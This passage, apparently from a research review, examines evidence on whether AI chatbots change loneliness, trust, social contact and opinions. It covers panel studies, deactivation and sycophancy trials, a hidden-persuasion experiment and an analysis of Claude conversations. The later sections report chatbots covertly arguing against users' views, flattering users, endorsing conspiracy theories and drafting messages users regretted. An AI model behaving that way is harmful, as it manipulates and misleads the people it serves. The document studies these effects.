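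Young adults are the best group to study for early effects on trust. People aged 30 or under showed some lasting change in whether they thought most people can be trusted, but older people showed none. Age made less difference on most other questions, and older people changed more on eight of them.

The test would miss a change that AI caused equally in everyone. If chatbots lowered everyone's trust by the same amount between the second and third rounds, the fall would change only the constant *α*, and *φ* would stay at 0.5. Vaisey and Kiley's later method can detect such a shift because it also models the average in each round. A model with no updating and no change in the average fitted more than half of their 536 datasets well, so shifts of this kind were also uncommon. But the panels ended in 2014, before anyone was using these chatbots.

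### How cross-lagged models work

Loneliness can change faster than values, and researchers already have panel data on loneliness and chatbot use. It is hard to tell which affects which. Cross-lagged models address this by using each one to predict the other at a later time.

1. Measure every person's loneliness and chatbot use in two or more rounds.
2. Predict later loneliness from both earlier measurements: loneliness₂ = constant + *a* × loneliness₁ + *b* × use₁.
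3. Predict later use in the same way: use₂ = constant + *c* × use₁ + *d* × loneliness₁.
4. Look at *b* and *d*. If *b* is positive, then of two people who were equally lonely at the start, the heavier user tended to be lonelier later. If *d* is positive, then of two people who used chatbots equally, the lonelier one tended to use them more later.

The model gets its name from *b* and *d*, which cross from one variable to the other after a time lag. If both are positive, loneliness and chatbot use may each be increasing the other.

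But *b* still compares different people. "Lonelier people use chatbots more" is a statement about who the heavy users are. "A person becomes lonelier after using them more" is about the ups and downs of one life. The two can even point in opposite directions, as in this invented example, which scores loneliness from 0 to 10:

| Person | Hours a week in spring | Loneliness that summer | Hours a week in autumn | Loneliness that winter |
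|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Carla | 9 | 9 | 11 | 8 |

On average, Carla uses chatbots for eight hours a week more than Anna and is six points lonelier, a difference of 0.75 points per hour. Yet all three people were less lonely after the season in which they used chatbots more, by half a point per extra hour. A straight line fitted to all six pairs of figures rises by 0.64 points per hour. A researcher who relied on that line would warn Carla to use chatbots less, although she was less lonely after using them more.

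To separate the two, researchers can model each person as having her own usual level, like the *U* in Kiley and Vaisey's model. They then test whether someone who uses chatbots more than usual is later lonelier than usual. This method requires at least three rounds. It removes the influence of constant traits, such as shyness, but not of things that change, such as losing a job, which could make someone lonelier and also give her more time for chatbots.

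### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Every four months, participants reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship, regular conversation or advice about life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots this way in each round, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

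Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use social chatbots more four months later, and that increased use predicted feeling more isolated. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which she would not expect chatbots to change. Her explanation is plausible and fits what Kiley and Vaisey found about settled attitudes.

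Measurement error is another possibility, because Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. Suppose everyone's true loneliness stays the same all year and chatbots have no effect on it, but lonelier people use them more, with a correlation of 0.4. If true loneliness accounts for 60% of the variation in people's answers, controlling for the first answer removes only part of the real difference in loneliness between people. Some of the remaining difference then appears as an effect of chatbot use, and the simple cross-lagged model gives a *b* of 0.14 standard deviations. With a better scale, where true loneliness accounts for 90% of the variation, *b* falls to 0.04.

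A false effect could therefore appear with a single question and almost disappear with a broader scale, which matches the pattern in the study. A model that includes each person's usual level would remove the error in this example, so how much the error matters depends on how well the analysis separated usual levels from changes.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events. A breakup tended to be followed by lower social connection but not by more chatbot use, so breakups probably don't explain the link. They call their analyses exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions.

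Average use didn't change significantly over the year. If isolation and chatbot use strongly reinforced each other, average use should have risen, unless other people were cutting back. Both measures support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots. The study provides weaker evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

### The Character.AI panel

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people who were already using Character.AI. They recruited 1,182 American adults through Prolific and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They measured three kinds of engagement:

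- Interaction intensity combined seven questions, including how long people chatted each day and whether they would be sorry to lose the chatbots.
- Companionship use came from people's stated reasons for using chatbots and from a few keywords describing their relationship with them, which a language model classified.
- Self-disclosure combined three questions about how easily people opened up to chatbots.

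Well-being was the average of six answers on a seven-point scale, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

People's habits tended to persist. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start usually still did a year later, and they also used them more for companionship. Zhang and colleagues then estimated a path from engagement to well-being through the time that people spent with others in person. These are their results in standard deviations, all for engagement at follow-up:

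| Kind of engagement | Link to time in person | Link from time in person to well-being | Path through time in person | Remaining link to well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use (keywords) | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third columns. For companionship use, −0.14 × 0.15 is about −0.02. Judging from the published figures, a standard deviation of well-being is about 1.4 points, so this path amounts to 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. Earlier companionship use predicted later companionship use at 0.28, so starting the path a year earlier reduces it to 0.28 × −0.14 × 0.15, or about −0.006.

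Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between engagement and well-being, but their figures don't support "mainly". The path through contact makes up only about 30% of the total link, and the part that doesn't run through contact is larger in every row of their results. That remaining part is never statistically significant, but this doesn't mean it is zero.

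The researchers also can't tell whether people first used chatbots more and then saw less of others, because they asked about in-person contact only at follow-up, when they also measured later chatbot engagement and well-being. Someone who fell ill between baseline and follow-up might have stayed at home, felt worse and used chatbots more. The equation linking chatbots to contact doesn't control for earlier well-being, so part of that link could also come from people who were unhappy from the start.

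The models also don't test whether low well-being leads to more chatbot use later, the direction for which Folk and Dunn have the better evidence. In a further check, Zhang and colleagues replaced engagement at follow-up with simulated values from earlier in the year. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as these values moved closer to the start. The link is therefore strongest when researchers measure engagement and well-being at the same time, which is also when it provides the least evidence about cause.

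Five of the seven researchers had already written *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). Its main result was that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). That paper compared Character.AI users at a single time, so it could not show whether low well-being came first. The panel improves on it by controlling for well-being a year earlier, and the remaining association is small. The panel doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because both papers study users of the same service with largely the same questions.

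About one American adult in 25 uses chatbots for companionship. If each of their scores fell by 0.1 standard deviations, the national average would fall by 0.004 standard deviations, far too little for a survey to detect.

### Who drops out

Only 37% of the Character.AI participants came back. About 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Folk and Dunn kept more of their sample, but only 979 of 2,149 people (46%) completed all four rounds.

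Average life satisfaction in the Character.AI panel was 4.99 in the first round and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers 1,182 people and the second only 439. People with lower well-being were more likely to return, so at least some of the fall is probably due to the change in who responded. Heavy users were less likely to return, with the odds of returning 37% lower for each increase of one standard deviation in interaction intensity. In the August paper, heavy users were also less likely to donate their chat histories. Both studies therefore have the least information about heavy users, who may matter most.

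Zhang and colleagues used a method called the Heckman correction to deal with this:

1. They estimated each person's chance of returning from well-being, chatbot use, age, gender, relationship status and other information from the first round, including how many tasks the person had completed on Prolific.
2. They converted that chance into a number that is high for people who returned even though similar people seldom did.
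3. They added this number to their equations as another predictor. If unmeasured reasons for returning also affect the outcome, it should absorb some of the distortion.

The number of tasks completed is useful here because it affects whether someone is still on Prolific but presumably not how chatbots affect them. The correction term was close to zero in the equations for well-being, which is mildly reassuring. It was between 0.15 and 0.18 in those for in-person contact, so the people who returned differed from those who didn't in ways related to how much they saw others.

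The correction assumes that unmeasured reasons for returning follow a particular statistical pattern, which nobody can check for people who have dropped out. The study would lose evidence against chatbots if a man gave up both Character.AI and Prolific after making new friends. It would lose evidence in favour of chatbots if a woman's nightly chats cheered her up so much that she stopped doing surveys for money.

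Zhang and colleagues counted 108 of the 439 people as having no engagement at follow-up, but they describe this group in some places as having stopped using chatbots and in others as having stopped using Character.AI. Anyone who had only left Character.AI may have moved to another service, and those who did should not be counted as having no engagement. The main results were similar without the 108, so the inconsistency probably has little effect on the estimates.

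### Repeated questions, changing products and existing users

Taking part in a panel can change people's answers. Kiley and Vaisey describe two ways this happens. Being asked about a subject may lead people to form an opinion they then keep, which looks like lasting change. Or they may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, which hides real change. With chatbots, the questions might also affect behaviour. A man who reports every four months how isolated he feels and how much he talks to a chatbot may start to connect the two and use the chatbot less.

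Researchers can check for this by adding new people in each round. If 24% of long-standing members use chatbots for company but 29% of newcomers do, and the two groups have the same mix of ages and backgrounds, the gap must come from repeated questioning, dropout or chance. Comparing the first-round answers of members who stayed with those of members who left would help show how much of the gap is due to dropout.

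Chatbots also change between rounds. Zhang and colleagues had no information about updates to Character.AI's models or rules during their study. Their first round alone lasted from September 2024 to September 2025, so people who joined at the end may have started with quite a different product from those who joined at the beginning. Someone who reports an hour a day in both rounds may have been using a chatbot whose replies became more affectionate or more cautious in between. If researchers knew when the updates took place, they could use the spread of starting dates to compare people who were at the same stage of the study but using different versions.

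The researchers also changed how they asked why people used Character.AI. In the first round, people chose a single main reason, and in the second they rated each reason separately. The new version is more realistic, since many people have several reasons, but the change makes it impossible to tell whether companionship use rose on that measure.

Everyone in the Character.AI panel had used the service for more than a month and had talked to at least three chatbots, and half had used it for over a year, so the sample excluded people who tried it once and disliked it. If chatbots affect people's social lives most in the first few weeks, the panel's first measurements already included that effect. Folk and Dunn's sample is better because most participants were not using chatbots socially in any given round, and some could start during the study. But those people chose when to start, perhaps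 because something in their lives had changed. Researchers can avoid that problem only by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot and who stops.

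## What experiments that give or remove AI show

Panel studies can't fully separate the effects of chatbots from the reasons people start using them. If researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or stop using one, both groups will have similar proportions of shy people, lonely people and people who have just lost a job.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 625 American ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to 14 days without AI and 319 to one day. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations.

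### Two weeks without AI

The researchers screened 7,900 people on Prolific between May and July 2026. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers included the one-day group so that everyone would experience giving up AI, which makes it harder for participants to guess which answers the researchers hope for.

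A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which would show messages sent from a phone. The researchers relied on people's own reports for other AI services used on a phone. Of the 263 people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 214 (81%) had gone the whole time without AI.

Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore mostly tested what happens when people lose a tool they use for practical tasks.

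These are the differences between the 14-day group and the one-day group, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Number of social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
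| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |

Emotional state and general well-being also did not change significantly during the two weeks or afterwards. The average difference in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but it grew significantly as the days passed.

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If 20% of a population were often lonely and loneliness followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would lower the share to about 17%. The estimate is also uncertain. The published significance levels imply margins of error of about 0.09 for the first loneliness result and 0.13 for the second, so there is no good evidence that the effect grew after the experiment. Zhao and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.3 or more. If the true effect on loneliness is 0.10, an identical experiment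 would fail to detect it about four times in ten.

In the final survey, 42% of the comments from the 14-day group described better social interactions, 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. About 8% mentioned asking people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI system for, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. This is the reverse of what happens when a population begins to ask AI before asking relatives.

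Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but the number of minutes they spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day. This fits the argument that small effects accumulate, but people weren't randomly assigned to start using ChatGPT in 2022 or 2026, so the early users may differ in other ways. For example, they may be more likely to work alone at a computer. The result for daily minutes is also weak evidence against an effect of heavy use, because everyone used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and people estimated their own use.

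### Payment, selection and expectations

People who complied earned a bonus of $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group. The larger bonus probably helped keep people in the study, since 14% of the 14-day group missed the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The true effect is larger than the estimate if the one-day group lost its loneliest people, and smaller if it lost sociable people who were too busy for surveys. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for the uneven dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured.

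The study included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. A programmer who can't do her job without it would presumably refuse, and so might a man who talks to a chatbot every night because he has nobody else. Giving up AI could be much worse for him than for the people in the study.

Participants also knew which group they were in, because they could tell whether ChatGPT was blocked. People who give up AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to others and so make plans with them, or they may tell the researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. The mood results count against the second possibility, because people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported feeling happier too.

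Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group did, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. If people exaggerated how much they had cut down, they may also have exaggerated how much less lonely they were. However, the usage data covered only ChatGPT and only some of the participants, so they could have missed a real reduction.

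The lasting drop in loneliness is odd if logged use really did go back to normal. People may have revived friendships during the break and kept them up, or they may have reported the change they expected. Records of phone calls from before, during and after the break would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Trials that assign a kind of AI

In several other trials, all or nearly all participants used a chatbot, and researchers randomly assigned which kind. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

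Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without AI, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues point out. Nearly half of the participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, and on average people spent only 5.3 minutes a day on the task. The trial therefore changed how people used AI more than how much they used it.

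People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot were lonelier at the end and socialised less, even after adjusting for how they had started. Usage time was not randomly assigned, so this finding has the same weakness as the panel studies. Differences in usage time also complicate the comparison between voice and text. People who spoke to the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people who typed averaged 4.4, and the researchers adjusted for this difference. But at six minutes a day, the adjustment compares a typical voice user with an unusually heavy text user, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. With that adjustment, voice users were slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything.

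Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to study whom people prefer to talk to about personal matters. Daily conversations shifted their preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70% of the chatbot group said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of the stranger group. The published statistics imply that about 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the stranger group had preferred AI beforehand, so most of the gap came from people becoming more willing to talk to a stranger after they had done it once, rather than from the chatbot making people prefer AI. They had found the strangers much less judgmental than they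 expected. If reliance on AI means having fewer such conversations, people may have fewer chances to discover this.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder by a chosen amount. At the warm end, its replies expressed feelings and a personal interest in the user. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

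In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. Yet users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

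*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of chatbot flattery over three weeks with 1,364 people in four groups. In three of the groups, each person had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot that supported their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The fourth group had no assigned chatbot. Users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. They also became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, though they still slightly preferred friends and family. They spent no less time with other people.

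The fourth group filled in only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones with the questions about satisfaction and time with others. So the 0.19-point gap is between users of two chatbots, and it can't show whether the flattering one made people less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot. The topics also make a large effect more likely, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations where someone was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help a friend.

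| Trial | What chance decided | Social outcomes | Mood and well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | Less lonely, more in-person contact | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice; topic | Slightly lonelier with personal topics than with free choice | Not a main outcome |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | No difference by warmth | Better mood right after talking to warm versions, but no lasting difference by warmth; slightly worse emotional health with emotional topics |
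| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Less satisfied with flattering than neutral AI; same time with others | Felt better right after talking to flattering AI, but no difference between chatbots in emotional well-being over the three weeks |

In most of the trials, using AI or going without it for a few weeks had little effect on people's general well-being. The clearest effects were on how people felt about AI and whether they wanted to use it again.

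Contact with other people increased when people gave up AI, but did not depend on whether the AI was flattering. These results are compatible because users of the flattering and neutral chatbots had the same number of conversations with them. If chatbots take time away from friends, they would have done so equally in both groups. Only the deactivation experiment compared using AI with going without it for long enough to show such an effect, so other researchers would need to repeat it.

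### Eight weeks of hidden argument

AI could also change a population's opinions. One possible route is a chatbot with a built-in slant that nudges its users whenever a subject comes up, until their views have moved without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups:

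- One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have a persuasive conversation.

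The size of the difference makes sense given the distinction Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) draw between receiving a message and accepting it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Everyone in a conversation that openly tries to persuade receives the argument, while someone who ordinarily uses AI for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly ever raise economic policy. The advantage of open persuasion is unlikely to disappear quickly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21-point effect faded at that rate, about eight points would be left after a month.

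In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more generally that AI systems' persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world. The covert experiment supports this claim, at least for hidden arguments about a single policy. It suggests that slow, deliberate manipulation through everyday chatbots is much less effective than many people feared.

But one point in eight weeks isn't small if it builds up. If every eight weeks added another point, opinion would move by 6.5 points in a year, far faster than religious belief has declined anywhere. If each added point instead faded as quickly as the effect of the open conversations, and kept fading at that rate, the total would level off at about 1.2 points. Eight weeks is too short to tell which is closer to the truth.

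The experiment also did not test unintended influence. All three groups used a chatbot, so anything ordinary chatbots do to their users, such as making them expect quick answers or presenting some moral views as obvious, would have affected every group and not shown up as a difference between them. The hidden arguments also opposed each person's own view, so they pushed people on opposite sides in opposite directions. Existing chatbots may instead push everyone in the same direction on hundreds of subjects, including some on which users have no opinion yet.

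### Why individual trials can't be scaled up

Suppose that two friends both use AI for advice, and that each phones the other once a week. Without AI, each would phone twice:

| Who gives up AI | Calls between them each week |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| One | 3 |
| Both | 4 |

Suppose a trial takes AI away from one of two friends and shows one extra call between them a week. If the whole country gave up AI, there would be two extra calls a week. The trial also would not count the extra call the other friend receives, because that friend isn't in it.

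The trial can also overstate the benefit of giving up AI. If her friend has time for only two calls a week, the woman who gives up AI may take one that would have gone to his sister. The trial records the woman's gain but misses the sister's loss. If everyone in a country gave up AI, people would compete for the same free evenings, and total contact might hardly rise. Such effects on other people, which economists call spillovers, can make an individual trial's result either too small or too large, so researchers can't simply multiply the 0.10 fall in loneliness by the number of people who use ChatGPT.

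Researchers can measure some spillovers by assigning whole groups. For example, they could pay everyone in some university halls of residence to give up AI, half of the residents in others, and nobody in the rest. If residents who kept using AI in the half-and-half halls became less lonely than residents of the halls where nobody was paid, they must have benefited from their neighbours giving it up. Such trials need more participants than trials that assign individuals, because residents of one hall tend to resemble each other. With 25 people per hall and a correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, so the researchers would need 2.2 times as many.

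Even whole-hall trials don't change wider social norms. Today, someone can phone a friend to ask how long to boil an egg without seeming strange. If most people came to think such questions were for chatbots, phoning might feel like an imposition, and people who had never used AI would phone less too. A person who gives up AI for two weeks experiences neither that change nor its reversal.

The effects of growing up with chatbots are even harder to test by experiment. Researchers would have to assign some five-year-olds to use chatbots until the age of 20 and others to avoid them, and few families would agree to that. The children who avoided chatbots would still have classmates who used them. By the time the results came in, the chatbots used at the start would be obsolete. Zhao and colleagues note that trials of first-time use are also becoming harder to run with adults, because fewer people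 have never used AI.

### Differences in access

To attribute a national trend to AI, researchers therefore need cases in which whole groups got AI at different times, or lost it, for reasons unrelated to how sociable they were. Suppose that one group of universities gives its students a free chatbot in autumn 2023 and a similar group doesn't until 2026. A survey asks students whether they confided in a friend in the past month. (The figures are invented.)

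| | 2021 | 2023, before access | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early universities | 62% | 60% | 55% |
| Late universities | 58% | 56% | 54% |

1. Take the change at the early universities after they provided the chatbot, which is −5 points.
2. Take the change at the late universities over the same two years, which is −2. This stands for what phones, rents and recovery from the pandemic would have done anyway.
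3. Subtract one from the other. The remaining −3 points are the estimated effect of access.
4. Check the earlier trends. Both groups fell by two points between 2021 and 2023, so it is plausible that they would have continued to move together.

This method, called difference-in-differences, fails if something else changed at the early universities in 2023, such as a new counselling service. It also underestimates the effect if students at the late universities were paying for chatbots themselves, as many would be. It needs large samples because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four surveys. With a design effect of 1.5, detecting a three-point difference reliably would take about 13,000 students in each survey.

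Italy's government banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users there. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the weekly activity of software developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The comparison could not rule out differences between the countries' developers, but because the ban began suddenly, a gradual cause such as rising rents is unlikely to explain any change.

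The ban did not fully cut off access, though. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that, on the first working day afterwards, Italians searched far more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. The increase faded over the next three days. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but short-lived fall in output and concluded that users had looked for and found ways around the block. Comparing Italy with France after the first week therefore partly meant comparing two countries where people could use ChatGPT.

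These studies measured programming and attempts to get around the ban. Detecting a change in loneliness the same way would have been nearly impossible. If one Italian in ten had been using ChatGPT, and each became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely without it, average loneliness nationwide would have fallen by 0.01 standard deviations. To detect this by comparing Italy with another country before and during the ban, researchers would have needed about 470,000 respondents in each of four surveys.

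One advantage of studying outages is that users can't predict them. If ChatGPT failed for six hours on a Tuesday, researchers could use phone records to check whether its regular users made more calls than on other Tuesdays. That would help show whether people turn to each other when AI is unavailable, at least among those who don't open another chatbot. But outages are too short to affect friendships or values.

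Age limits last longer. If a companion service admits only people aged 18 or over, researchers can compare people who have just turned 18 with people who are about to. The two groups are almost the same age, so if companion use and loneliness both jump at 18, that would be some evidence that companion use increases loneliness. But people also leave school and home around that age, so researchers would need to check that loneliness didn't jump at 18 in surveys from before the service existed. They would also need to allow for younger users who lie about their age.

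### Telling AI apart from its rivals

Where AI spread everywhere at once, researchers can still compare what each explanation predicts. If the share of people who confide in friends is falling, for example, the main candidates imply roughly the following:

| Explanation | When the fall should start | Where it should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | Years before 2022 | Among heavy phone users, whether or not they use AI |
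| The pandemic | 2020, with some recovery later | Where restrictions lasted longest |
| Housing costs | As rents rise | Among young renters in expensive cities |
| AI | After late 2022 | In groups that took up AI early |

A fall that began in 2012 and continued at the same pace after 2022 would be poor evidence for an effect of AI. The evidence would be better if the fall steepened in 2023, first among the earliest users, though early users also differ from others in age, education and type of work. The explanations can also combine. If someone moves to a cheaper town far from her friends and turns to a chatbot because of the move, housing and AI each explain part of why she confides in her friends less.

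It would also help to know whether more AI use goes with more change, but this dose-response test has complications. In the British trial that randomly assigned people to warmer or colder chatbots, attachment rose with warmth up to a moderate level and then fell. A researcher who compared only the coldest and warmest versions could have underestimated the effect of those in between, and the typical model released in 2025 fell in that middle range. People also choose how much they use AI, so a link between heavy use and loneliness across regions could mean that lonely regions use more AI.

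Researchers can guard against this by also tracking an outcome that AI shouldn't affect but other possible causes should. The number of friends who live within half an hour's travel would be a better choice than shared meals, because in-person contact in general rose when people stopped using ChatGPT. Rising rents can scatter friends across a country within a few years, but a chatbot is unlikely to. If confiding fell most in the regions where AI spread fastest, but friends also moved furthest apart there, researchers should suspect housing before AI.

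## What conversation records and public language show

Every chatbot conversation leaves a dated record of what the user asked and what the system replied. Companies can count millions of these records without relying on anyone's memory. But the records rarely show what people did afterwards, or whom they would have asked if they hadn't used the chatbot.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might mislead people or take decisions out of their hands, and found a severe form of each in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

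### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

| What AI could distort | How it could happen to her | Severe form in a conversation |
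|---|---|---|
| Belief | The AI leads her to think the forest is degraded scrubland | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgment | The AI pressures her into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Action | The AI drafts a public comment that misstates her position | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

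The researchers could seldom tell someone's real values from a transcript, so they mostly rated the potential for distortion. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and shapes the patient's understanding of the illness. Whether that power does harm depends on how the doctor uses it. Losing a skill or deferring to someone doesn't count as disempowerment in itself.

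But this definition of disempowerment rests on a particular view of values. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI system that substitutes its own moral judgment for a user's risks disempowering her, even if the judgment is well meant. Someone who thinks moral questions have better and worse answers may care more about whether the judgment was right. Both could accept the same counts but disagree about which cases were bad.

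The researchers relied on AI to classify the conversations:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. In tests it kept nearly 90% of those with moderate or severe signs.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.
3. Software grouped similar cases, and a language model wrote a summary of each group.

On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

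Severe potential for distorted belief was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. When the researchers included moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% each for health and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

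These are rates per conversation, not per person. If a user has 200 conversations a year, each with the same 0.076% risk, their chance of at least one severe case of potentially distorted belief that year is about 14%. If instead all the cases come from a few people whose every conversation is a severe case, only 0.076% of users are affected. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which is closer to the truth, because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts.

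According to the group summaries, users in conversations with potential for distorted value judgment typically wanted a verdict on someone in their life or on their own behaviour, and seldom disputed the answer. In conversations with potential for distorted action, users often got complete scripts, such as a message to a partner, and appeared to send them unchanged. These descriptions should be discounted somewhat, because Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that summaries from the same tool tend to "assume the worst", for example by describing agreement with a user as uncritical sycophancy.

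The researchers also found signs that distortion had actually happened, for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some people had ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The study found no cases for value judgments, but a case counted only if the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation, such as regret. Someone who asks whether it would be wrong to skip a cousin's wedding, accepts the AI's answer and feels fine about it gives no such sign, so the method would miss this kind of acceptance however common it was.

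### The rise in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't compare December 2025 with the previous December. Instead they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

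Part of the explanation is that more of the rated conversations were about personal subjects. But the rates also rose within the six riskiest subjects, so a change of subject can't account for everything. Signs of vulnerability became more common too, and the researchers give three possible reasons that they could not separate:

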